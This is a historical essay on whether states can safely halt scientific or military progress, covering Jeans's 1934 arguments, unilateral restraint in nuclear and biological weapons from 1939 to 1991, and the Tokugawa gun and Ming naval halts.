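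Jeans said that stopping science altogether would leave the community "crystallised in its present state", with a growing population and nothing to do but wait for famine, pestilence or war. He asked whether it would not be better to risk the fate of Icarus than to accept that of the bees and ants. Butler had once compared people who stop inventing to the same insects.

The predicted famine would be an absolute loss, so the prediction would apply even if every country stopped. But speakers at the same meeting gave reasons to doubt it. According to Collins, the physicist F. E. Smith argued in a lecture that refrigeration and synthetic fertilisers had banished the fear of scarcity for hundreds of years. The economist Sir Josiah Stamp worried about the effects of a population that would soon stop growing. Smith was probably too confident, and Collins remarks that food looked plentiful from well-fed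 Britain. Even so, it is hard to see how a ten-year holiday in physics and chemistry could have starved the country.

Jeans's other objection was that the cure for the troubles science causes is more science. He agreed with Ewing that man had gained control over nature before gaining control over himself, and admitted that this might wreck civilisation. He put his hopes in psychology, which might at last enable people to know themselves, and in a morality "and, if possible, even a religion" consistent with that psychology. He also wanted birth control, eugenics and research in agriculture and industry, all of which he expected to reduce the population pressure that drives nations to war.

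This programme is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can control the direction of science. A government can choose whether to fund psychologists or physicists, even though it can't choose what its psychologists will discover. The bishop made a choice of this kind when he exempted physiology. He and Jeans both thought that human nature lagged behind knowledge and that able people should work on the problem, but they disagreed about whether physics had to wait in the meantime. Jeans said that human nature changes very slowly, which suggests that his remedy would be slow too, and he did not explain what would protect civilisation until it worked.

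### An agreed halt

Jeans spoke only of "the country which called a halt" and did not discuss an agreement under which all the rivals would stop together. His argument from competition does not count against such an agreement, because no country would fall behind if all of them stopped. His opponents had most reason to want this kind of agreement, and the 1903 railway memorandum omits it too. The bishop's words fit a general closure at least as well as a British one, so Jeans may have refuted a proposal that the bishop never made.

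Members of the Association were familiar with the idea of agreed restraint. Ewing had mentioned Geneva, and in 1929 the geologist Thomas Holland had used his presidential address to argue for international control of minerals, which would have restrained the use of science in war without closing laboratories. He reasoned that modern weapons required more kinds of mineral than any one country possessed, so controlling the supply could help keep the peace.

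Two other speakers at Aberdeen, Norman Campbell and C. C. Paterson, considered what they called a "scientific truce". They did not think science was wholly beneficial, and they criticised colleagues who were too quick to defend it. But they objected that a truce would demand more unity and consistency of purpose than some less drastic form of control, so nations that could agree to stop all research could presumably agree to something milder that would make stopping unnecessary.

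This objection does address an agreed halt, but it isn't conclusive. A total ban may be easier to verify than a partial one, since an inspector can see that a laboratory is shut more easily than he can tell what the people in an open one intend. But it may be harder to agree on, because everyone would have to give up so much that is useful. Campbell and Paterson preferred foresight, and offered a history of the photoelectric cell, a device that turns light into an electric current, as the sort of study that might make the next invention less of a surprise. Hopkins had made a similar suggestion in 1933, for a standing body of the country's best minds to study the social effects of new knowledge, modelled on Salomon's House, the college of researchers in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*.

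### Stamp's proposal to control the pace

Stamp, chairman of Britain's largest railway company and the Association's treasurer, wanted to slow down the use of discoveries but leave research alone. In a lecture to the Association in 1933 he had defined economic progress as "the orderly assimilation of innovation into the general standard of life". According to the Evening Post's *Economic Change* (1934), he proposed at Aberdeen that the state make this assimilation more orderly by helping workers to move out of declining industries. He also wanted it to give some support to ageing plant, so that machines did not become obsolete too quickly.

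Time magazine reported the meeting in 1934 as a debate between Jeans and Stamp on whether science should take a holiday. It printed a dialogue in which Stamp complains that scientists are "chaotic" in their discoveries and Jeans answers that no one can control the direction of science. The magazine constructed this exchange from addresses they gave on different days and platforms, and admitted that the two men "did not talk that way face to face". It also said Stamp seemed to think a holiday would do no great harm, which makes his views sound closer to the bishop's than his proposals were.

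Stamp set out his position more fully in 1936, when he was president himself. The Spectator (1936) summarises his address as arguing that society can easily adjust to change at a pace set by the working life of a man and the physical life of a machine. Few people and even fewer machines can switch from one trade to another, so faster change wastes both. The end of population growth would make this worse. While the population is growing, a declining industry can shrink relative to the others just by not recruiting. When the population is falling, an industry has to expand rapidly just to keep the same number of workers, and more of the others have to dismiss people.

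He put the annual cost of "the craze for novelty" at about 3 percent of the national income, or £120 million. This was roughly the value of the extra goods that the discarded machines and idle workers could have produced if society had been willing to wait a little for new things. He thought the calculation left out the damage unemployment does to a person's character and happiness.

Stamp therefore suggested that society might change when it applied discoveries, delaying some but not all. He complained that some valuable uses of science, such as better feeding, came too slowly because nobody could profit from them. He also wanted any new money for research to go more to the biological and human sciences than to applied physics.

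The proposal avoids Jeans's objection that nobody can control the direction of science. A government that waits until an invention exists can predict its effects much better than one that must decide which laboratory to close. Stamp's estimate also casts doubt on the idea that the fastest country always gains. If Britain was wasting 3 percent of its income by scrapping machines too early, replacing them more slowly could have made it richer.

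But industries on a slower timetable would still face foreign competition. A British mill that keeps its old looms until they wear out may lose foreign customers to a mill that replaces its looms sooner. A tariff could protect the British mill's sales at home, but not its exports. Stamp knew that trade was a problem for any attempt to manage innovation. In 1933 he had argued against socialism on the grounds that planning foreign trade would demand "qualities far beyond anything yet attainable", and his own scheme would have needed some of the same qualities.

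The same calculation does not apply to weapons. A country may save more than it loses by delaying a better loom, because the old loom still makes good cloth. Keeping old bombers until they wear out also saves money, but they may be useless if an enemy has replaced its own.

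## One-sided restraint in weapons research, 1939–1991

Jeans's argument is hardest to answer when a country halts weapons research. Yet on several occasions between 1939 and 1991, scientists and governments withheld certain results or gave up one type of weapon or experiment. They never stopped most weapons research, and how much they risked depended largely on which weapons and research they kept.

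### Fission secrecy, 1939–1940

In January 1939 news reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had spent years looking for a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. He feared that uranium would make one possible and that Germany would use it to build a bomb. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard's plan let research continue. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

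When Szilard first raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. In March both men's experiments showed that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team had just published its own discovery of the neutrons, still had to be persuaded.

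Szilard thought that Columbia should continue to withhold its results even if Joliot published his. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to do the same, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. This is an odd kind of unilateral restraint, since the side that practises it gains information on the other. However, it also gives up the credit for its discoveries, which Joliot was not willing to do.

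In early April Joliot cabled that he wished to publish. He and his colleagues had several reasons. They believed in open science. They also expected industrial power from uranium long before any bomb, and they needed to be first in print to raise money for that work. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. They doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Finally, they had read a news report that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery, which suggested that the secret was out. The report was mistaken, because that group had found a different and harmless kind of neutron.

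The next paper from Joliot's team, which estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, appeared on 22 April. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, writes that the leading American and British physicists agreed to the plan and Joliot refused. This is a little unfair to Joliot. Szilard, in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, describes his letter of 2 February as proposing that nobody publish if the neutrons turned out to exist. But in the letter itself, as Weart summarises it, Szilard wrote that no definite conclusion had been reached and that a cable might follow, and no cable came for nearly two months.

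The outbreak of war and the fall of France led physicists to keep fission research secret, which Szilard's cables had failed to do. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks a committee of physicists was censoring the whole field without government help. Columbia had already withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German physicists measured the same quantity later that year, got it wrong, and turned to heavy hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

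The United States gave up almost nothing for this advantage, because its research continued. Individual physicists, however, had to wait for recognition, and Szilard had suggested paying the younger ones extra to make up for it.

But readers could learn something from the journals' silence. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. The bookseller J. F. Ptak points out that Flyorov and a colleague had published an important paper on uranium in the *Physical Review* in 1940, so Flyorov had reason to expect a response to it.

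Flyorov's letter probably did not start the Soviet programme by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg report in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet spies revealed the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. Flyorov's inference was still correct, and it did not depend on the spies' reports.

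### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the United States. Several American scientists and politicians, including the physicist Edward Teller, responded by proposing an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite heavy hydrogen, whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, told President Truman that such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

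The commission asked its scientific advisers what to do. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for urgent studies of how to produce more uranium and plutonium, and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. It also supported research on "boosters", which use a small amount of fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient. It opposed only the Super, although its members thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

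All eight agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that time, but disagreed about what the country should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, signed a majority annex in favour of giving up the weapon unconditionally. They argued that its power had no inherent limit, that using it would mean slaughtering vast numbers of civilians, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also argued that the United States could set an example by refusing to build it, and so place some limits on war.

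The majority answered the objection that the Russians might build a Super anyway by saying that an American programme would not deter them, and that if they ever used one, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. The second answer is more important because it means that the policy did not depend on the Russians following the American example. A country with enough atomic bombs to destroy its enemy's cities would gain little deterrence from being able to destroy each city with a single bomb.

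In a minority annex, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to declare that starting such a programme was wrong, and at the same time to invite other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought other countries would probably detect the tests of anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

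This arrangement was promising for technical reasons. According to the main report, only an actual explosion could show whether a design worked. A pledge would therefore have prohibited the one stage that a country could not easily skip or hide, although a country that cheated might still have done all the theoretical work in secret.

The report describes the minority's promise as conditional on the Soviet response, but the minority's annex does not say what the United States should do if Moscow refused. The majority's promise is not entirely clear either. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he then conceded that the annex he had signed said the bomb should "never be produced".

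### Truman's question

Truman referred the matter to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Lilienthal agreed with the advisers. He feared that a crash programme would hide how far American policy already depended on weapons of mass destruction, and that it might end the last good chance of finding an alternative.

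Acheson took longer to decide and talked to people on both sides. Gordon Arneson, his adviser on atomic energy, recalled decades later for the WGBH television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer at length but could not follow his argument. In Arneson's account, Acheson asked, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" Arneson himself told an interviewer for the Truman Library that if the United States had not built the bomb, the Russians certainly would have, and so would the British and the French.

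The three men went to see Truman on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and they all said yes. "We have no choice, we'll go ahead," he replied, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009). Lilienthal tried to argue against going ahead, but Truman cut him off. An account from Oxford University Press says Truman had made up his mind beforehand and that Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes.

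Truman asked what the Russians could do. The advisers had already accepted that the Soviet Union might build the bomb, and had argued that the United States would be safe even if that happened. To answer their argument, Truman needed to know what the Soviet Union would gain by being first and how quickly the United States could respond. There is no sign that anyone at the meeting asked about either.

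In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. This left room for an agreed halt, but few people expected one after years of failed negotiations at the United Nations. According to The New York Review of Books, a secret order for an all-out effort followed in early March.

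### Whether the United States could have waited

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. The United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs, as the committee wanted, and would have started work on the Super only when it saw a reason to.

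On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device called Mike, which exploded with the force of ten million tons of TNT (ten megatons). The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel on 12 August 1953, but it was much smaller, and its design could not be enlarged indefinitely. It was probably weaker than King, an ordinary American atomic bomb of half a megaton that had been ready since November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its first true superbomb in November 1955, three years after Mike.

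York supposes that the August 1953 test would have alarmed the United States into a crash programme with more support than the real one had in 1950. The programme would also have had better computers and the results of the booster experiments. He therefore expects that it would have succeeded in about the same time as the real one, or a little less. He considers two possible dates for the Soviet superbomb.

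| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst plausible case, the United States would have lost its three-year lead and finished at most a few months before or after the Soviet Union. York thinks this would hardly have mattered, because a country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories. In the most probable case, the United States would have kept much of its lead. He reasons that the Mike test had shown the Russians that a much better design existed, and that without this knowledge they would have taken longer to find it.

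Andrei Sakharov worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1948 and later became a dissident. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that Stalin and his police chief, Beria, already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have stopped them from building it. He believed that if the Americans had halted work on their own bomb, Stalin and Beria would have seen this as a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it as soon as they could.

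York's calculation already assumes that the Russians would have continued, although many people quote Sakharov as if he had refuted York. The two men differ about how much the Russians could have gained, and on this the test dates support York. A government determined to exploit American restraint still needed a workable design, and Sakharov says that his colleagues found theirs only in 1954. If they had tested it when they actually did, they would have been at most five months ahead of an American programme that started late.

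York's most probable case is less well supported. He suggests that the Russians may have learned something useful from Mike's fallout, but Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to analyse, and that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The Russians could still infer from the size of the explosion that something better was possible, though it is hard to say how many years that knowledge saved them.

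York only briefly considers a worse case. He assumes that the United States would have started work after detecting the smaller Soviet bomb of 1953. If the Soviets had skipped that step and tested nothing until they had a superbomb, the first warning would have come in November 1955, and the United States might have been more than two years behind. York argues that its atomic bombs would have protected it even then. He is probably right, since a Soviet leader considering an attack would still have expected to lose his cities. But a president in 1950 would have had to trust this reasoning without knowing any of the dates, and while the Soviet atomic arsenal was growing. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, a government study that spring projected that the arsenal would grow from 20 bombs to about 200 by 1954.

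The United States could probably have waited safely, but waiting probably would not have prevented the superbomb from being built. York thought a delay might have lasted until power passed to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. He put the chance that they would have prevented the superbomb at much less than even, but thought the possible benefit justified a small risk.

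### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

Eisenhower and Khrushchev soon stopped testing nuclear weapons. On 31 March 1958, having just finished a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would hold no more unless the West continued. The United States was about to begin a large series and went ahead with it. In August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and held its last tests before the pause in early November, a few days after the Americans and British had stopped.

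The testing halt that followed lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere and could resume its own tests if the other cheated. Negotiators in Geneva argued about how to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, and how many inspections this would require. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

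In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he intended to resume nuclear testing. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans, who had more to learn from them, and Khrushchev lectured him in front of the others on leaving politics to the politicians. The tests began on 1 September, and the Soviet Union carried out more than fifty in about two months, including a fifty-megaton explosion, the largest ever.

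The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy justifiably complained that the Russians had prepared in secret while their diplomats were still negotiating, and he promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. Yet the harm was fairly small, because the United States had kept its laboratories and arsenal and needed less than eight months to resume testing in full. The halt had also spared both countries, and everyone downwind of them, a good deal of fallout.

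### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood argued that two frightened states will each see the other's friendly gestures as tricks, so a single gesture, however generous, achieves little. He thought negotiation had the same problem, since each side suspects every proposal. He instead recommended a long series of small one-sided steps, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

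A government that follows the scheme first announces publicly that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces each step and its timing in advance, and invites its rival to do something comparable without specifying what. It carries out the step on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. Each step must be easy to verify and must leave the country able to defend itself and to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The steps should also vary in kind and place, so that they do not add up to a serious weakness anywhere. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If it takes advantage, the government resists firmly at that point and keeps the remaining steps small.

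Osgood's scheme addresses the security dilemma. A rival that is only afraid gets repeated evidence that it can relax, while one that wants superiority gains very little before it reveals its aim. The scheme's weakness is that steps small enough to be safe may also be too small to persuade anyone. A large reduction might persuade a suspicious government, but its size would also make it dangerous to make first.

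The majority annex of 1949 does not fit the scheme because it recommended one large, permanent sacrifice and asked for nothing in return. Fermi and Rabi's proposal came closer, since it combined an announced step with an invitation, but they planned no further steps. The Soviet halt of March 1958 was public and one-sided, but Khrushchev had chosen a moment when he gave up little by stopping, and the Americans could see that.

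In June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Khrushchev said he would stop producing strategic bombers, and the two governments dropped objections to each other's positions at the United Nations. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

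The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this the Kennedy experiment and thought it supported Osgood's theory. It does so only partly, because the missile crisis had already frightened both leaders, and they might have reached a treaty without the gestures. Both countries also continued to test underground, at a faster rate than before. They had given up the kind of test that was easiest to detect and least important to their laboratories.

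### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons unconditionally, without waiting for any other country. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

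Nixon's advisers had told him that biological weapons were of little use. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the wrong people, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. As a nuclear power, it also had good reason to avoid a competition in biological weapons. They are relatively cheap, so by perfecting them it would have shown poorer countries how to threaten it.

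President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American offensive biological weapons programme made it easier to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and possession of these weapons. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and signed it in 1972. It then expanded its own programme, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed many thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

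The Russians knew what Nixon had announced, but many apparently did not believe it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were continuing in secret. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding the Russians false reports of a hidden programme. If so, American intelligence was undermining the example Nixon had set. The convention did not provide for inspections that could have settled the matter.

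The American decision to give up biological weapons failed completely to stop Soviet research. It is much less clear that the decision left the United States worse off. The country fell behind in biological weapons, and in a war the Soviet Union could have used agents for which the United States had no good treatment. But American biological weapons would not have helped treat the victims. A threat to retaliate with them would have added little to the nuclear threat, and the American programme had not stopped the Soviet one during the decades when both existed.

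The greater danger came from trusting the treaty too much. American officials suspected violations, especially after Sverdlovsk, but badly underestimated the Soviet programme. If they had known its extent, the United States might have spent more on defence against disease, which Nixon's decision allowed. Intelligence and verification had failed, and continuing to produce the weapons would not have corrected that.

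### Gorbachev's test halt of 1985–1987

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since March, announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times, although the United States carried out more than twenty tests before the halt ended.

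The Reagan administration said the United States had to test nuclear weapons as long as it depended on them, both to develop new warheads and to check the reliability of old ones. It also observed that the Russians had tested heavily before stopping and might be cheating. Gorbachev tried to address the suspicion of cheating. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists from the private Natural Resources Defense Council set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. This was a considerable concession from a government that had resisted inspection for forty years, but it did not change American policy.

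Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice by inviting a matching step, announcing his own clearly and working to make it verifiable. But he kept asking Reagan to give up the same thing, which Reagan wanted to keep whatever the Soviet Union did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The United States conducted another nuclear test on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February after nearly nineteen months without a test. Soviet generals disliked the halt, and the weapons laboratories lost time on new designs, but thousands of existing warheads still deterred an attack. The Soviet Union could therefore sustain a one-sided halt for some time, but the halt did not achieve its aim.

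### The nuclear cuts of 1991

In September 1991 the United States acted first, and this time the Soviet Union responded within eight days. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had made it unclear who would control the thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across the Soviet republics. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and the Soviet government might not have lasted that long.

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the nuclear warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about two thousand weapons in all. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the withdrawal depend on its answer. On 5 October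 Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Yeltsin confirmed and extended the promises after the Soviet Union broke up in December.

Bush's initiative is probably the most successful example of what Osgood proposed, although its first step was large. Bush could take such a step because the weapons had lost most of their purpose. Soviet forces were leaving eastern Europe, and short-range American missiles in Germany could now hit little except Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Gorbachev wanted the weapons back under central control as much as Bush did. Each government therefore preferred to cut if the other did, as in a stag hunt, and Bush's announcement was enough to assure Gorbachev that he would not be cutting alone.

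The two sides arranged no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping some of its promises. Russia still has one to two thousand tactical nuclear weapons by most outside estimates, while the United States has about two hundred. Even so, Russia had withdrawn these weapons from the other former Soviet republics by the middle of 1992, before those republics could use them to become nuclear powers.

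## What stopping has cost countries: findings of historians and economists since 1979

The weapons cases are only a partial test of Jeans's prediction, because those governments gave up particular weapons and kept the rest of their science. Countries that stopped for generations can help show whether stopping leads to decline in industry, wealth, defence and culture. The two standard examples are Japan, which reputedly gave up guns in the seventeenth century, and China, which stopped sending out the world's largest fleets in the fifteenth. Economists have instead estimated how much of a country's growth comes from its own research.

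### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them for the armies of a long civil war, and by the 1590s gunners made up about thirty percent of Japanese forces. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan went back to the sword after 1637 and did without guns for more than two hundred years, until an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

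Japanese historians have rejected this story since the 1980s. Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) that they found records of guns in the hands of every class. In 1641, villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 2,173 guns, over 500 more than seven years earlier. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200. The "sword hunt" of 1588 required peasants to hand over firearms, but its main purpose was to stop them from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class.

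Gunmaking also continued after 1637. The smiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653, and their output did not fall to a few hundred a year at most until around the end of the century. Peasants used guns to hunt and to scare boar and deer from their crops. Warriors practised marksmanship as a martial art and carried guns in processions. Galindo García (2026) describes in *Tools and regalia* how the gun took on roles ranging from tool to regalia.

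Japan nearly stopped improving its guns. The Japanese knew by 1643 of the flintlock, which replaced the matchlock in Europe. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun (the military ruler) in 1721, but Japan never adopted it. Some historians think peace had simply removed the reason to improve weapons. But the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, also deliberately restricted gunmaking. They licensed the smiths, required approval for each order, and paid some of them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so they would not need to sell in secret.

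In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy (2021) quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth, who holds that the shogunate deliberately ended both gun manufacturing and innovation. lupusyonderboy also complains that Perrin's critics move too easily from showing that he got the causes wrong to denying that Japan abandoned firearms at all. There is some truth in this. The production figures rule out a complete end to manufacturing, but Japanese guns of 1850 were still much like those of 1600. Japan therefore halted most development of guns but kept using them, the reverse of a policy that permits research and bans use.

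Japan's halt lasted because the shogun could bind all the domain lords at once, so none of them had to fear that a neighbour was buying better guns. The lords couldn't easily buy guns abroad, because the shogunate had expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch to Nagasaki. The sea also protected Japan from foreign states, and after its invasions of Korea failed in the 1590s, it fought no major foreign war until the nineteenth century.

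When a rival did arrive, Japan could not adapt in time. Writers had been calling for foreign weapons since the 1820s, and in 1842 the scholar Sakuma Shōzan judged the coastal defences of Edo, the shogun's capital, inadequate. But the shogunate was short of money and feared that lords who rearmed would turn against it. After Perry's visit, it signed treaties that limited Japan's control over its tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts. The shogunate fell in 1868, in a conflict that Howell describes as Japan's first on a large scale in two centuries (*Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, 2024).

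The new government bought and copied foreign technology so quickly that Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. A country can therefore recover from two centuries of military stagnation, whereas Jeans's argument depends on the premise that it cannot. Japan's recovery was easier because Perry had come for a treaty and not for a colony. The shoguns did not benefit from the recovery. Their policy had kept them in power for most of those two centuries, but it then left them unable to resist either the foreigners or their own lords.

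Perrin also concluded that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". Watt (1979), reviewing the book in *a giant step back*, could not see that the story proved this, and he was right. Japan gave up better guns but not growth, since its population, cities and farmland all expanded during the seventeenth century.

### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming emperors of China sent seven fleets, some carrying more than 20,000 men, under the eunuch admiral Zheng He to south-east Asia, India, Arabia and east Africa. According to Diamond's *How to Get Rich*, a new emperor then sided with a faction that disliked the navy, decided that the ships were a waste of money, and ordered the shipyards dismantled. He writes that because China had only one emperor, the order applied everywhere, and the country lost its tradition of building ocean-going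 ships.

The new emperor was eight years old, and the decision to stop Zheng He's voyages came from officials who had been trying to end them for over a decade, as Siu (2023) shows in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*. The Yongle emperor, who began the voyages, had let his eunuchs draw money for the fleets directly from the treasuries and had kept the goods they brought back. The officials had to find the money and received none of the income. Siu argues that the voyages made a profit, so officials opposed them mainly because of who controlled the proceeds.

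The officials got the voyages stopped in 1421, after lightning burned down three new palace halls and Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven. He resumed the voyages in 1424 but died six months later. His son cancelled them, and his grandson sent out a last fleet in 1431. Each halt lasted only as long as its supporters controlled the court. When the boy emperor came to the throne in 1435, the officials made it much harder to start again. They dismissed the naval troops, broke up the large ships or converted them for use on rivers and the coast, and stopped buying goods for export. They also gave the emperor a fixed allowance and took back control of the rest of the revenue. Some later emperors wanted new voyages, but none managed to send one.

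After the state gave up its fleets, it left trade in the South China Sea and the Indian Ocean to private Chinese merchants, according to a textbook from Macmillan. Much of this trade was smuggling, often with the help of local officials, until the court legalised it in 1567. According to the same textbook, the fleets had followed established routes for diplomatic purposes. This makes it doubtful that China gave up an age of discovery. In *Disunity is strength*, an essay in Prospect, Diamond asks why Chinese ships did not sail round Africa and colonise Europe. A simple answer is that nobody at the Ming court had any reason to want them to.

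The Portuguese, a maritime rival, reached China's southern coast in the 1510s, about eighty years after Zheng He's last voyage. Chinese coastal fleets defeated them in 1521 and 1522, so ending the voyages had not left the country helpless. No European navy decisively defeated China until Britain's did in the war of 1839 to 1842. By 1850, according to The Common Reader's *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't*, Chinese income per head was one-fifth of Britain's. But this was four centuries after the voyages ended, and Britain owed its lead mainly to industry, which more voyages would not have given China.

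China also had dangerous rivals on land. In 1449 the Mongols captured the emperor in battle, and treasure ships could not have prevented that. A government that gives up one technology can spend the money on a more pressing threat, as the Ming did on the northern frontier. Whether this is wise depends on which rival later proves more dangerous, and no official in 1435 could have known that it would be England, then a small kingdom.

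### Competition between states and Cardwell's law

Diamond contrasts the Chinese court with the many courts of Europe. In his telling, Columbus asked for ships in Italy, France and Portugal, then asked two Spanish dukes, and all of them refused. The king and queen of Spain refused once before they agreed. After Columbus came back with news of his discovery, ten other countries eventually joined the race for colonies. Diamond concludes that no ruler could abolish a technology throughout Europe, because some other ruler would try it and the rest would copy it if it worked.

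If this is right, it explains why the halts in China and Japan lasted so long. In each country one government ruled everyone who might have defied it, and the nearest state that wanted to take advantage was far away. In Europe, a state that halted had neighbours that had not agreed to stop. But this contrast is too neat, because India also had many competing states and did not produce an industrial revolution, and China was unified for most of the period in which it invented printing, gunpowder and the compass. Diamond also says that an emperor's decision abolished clocks throughout China, but he doesn't name the emperor, and the Qing emperors of the eighteenth century collected European clocks enthusiastically.

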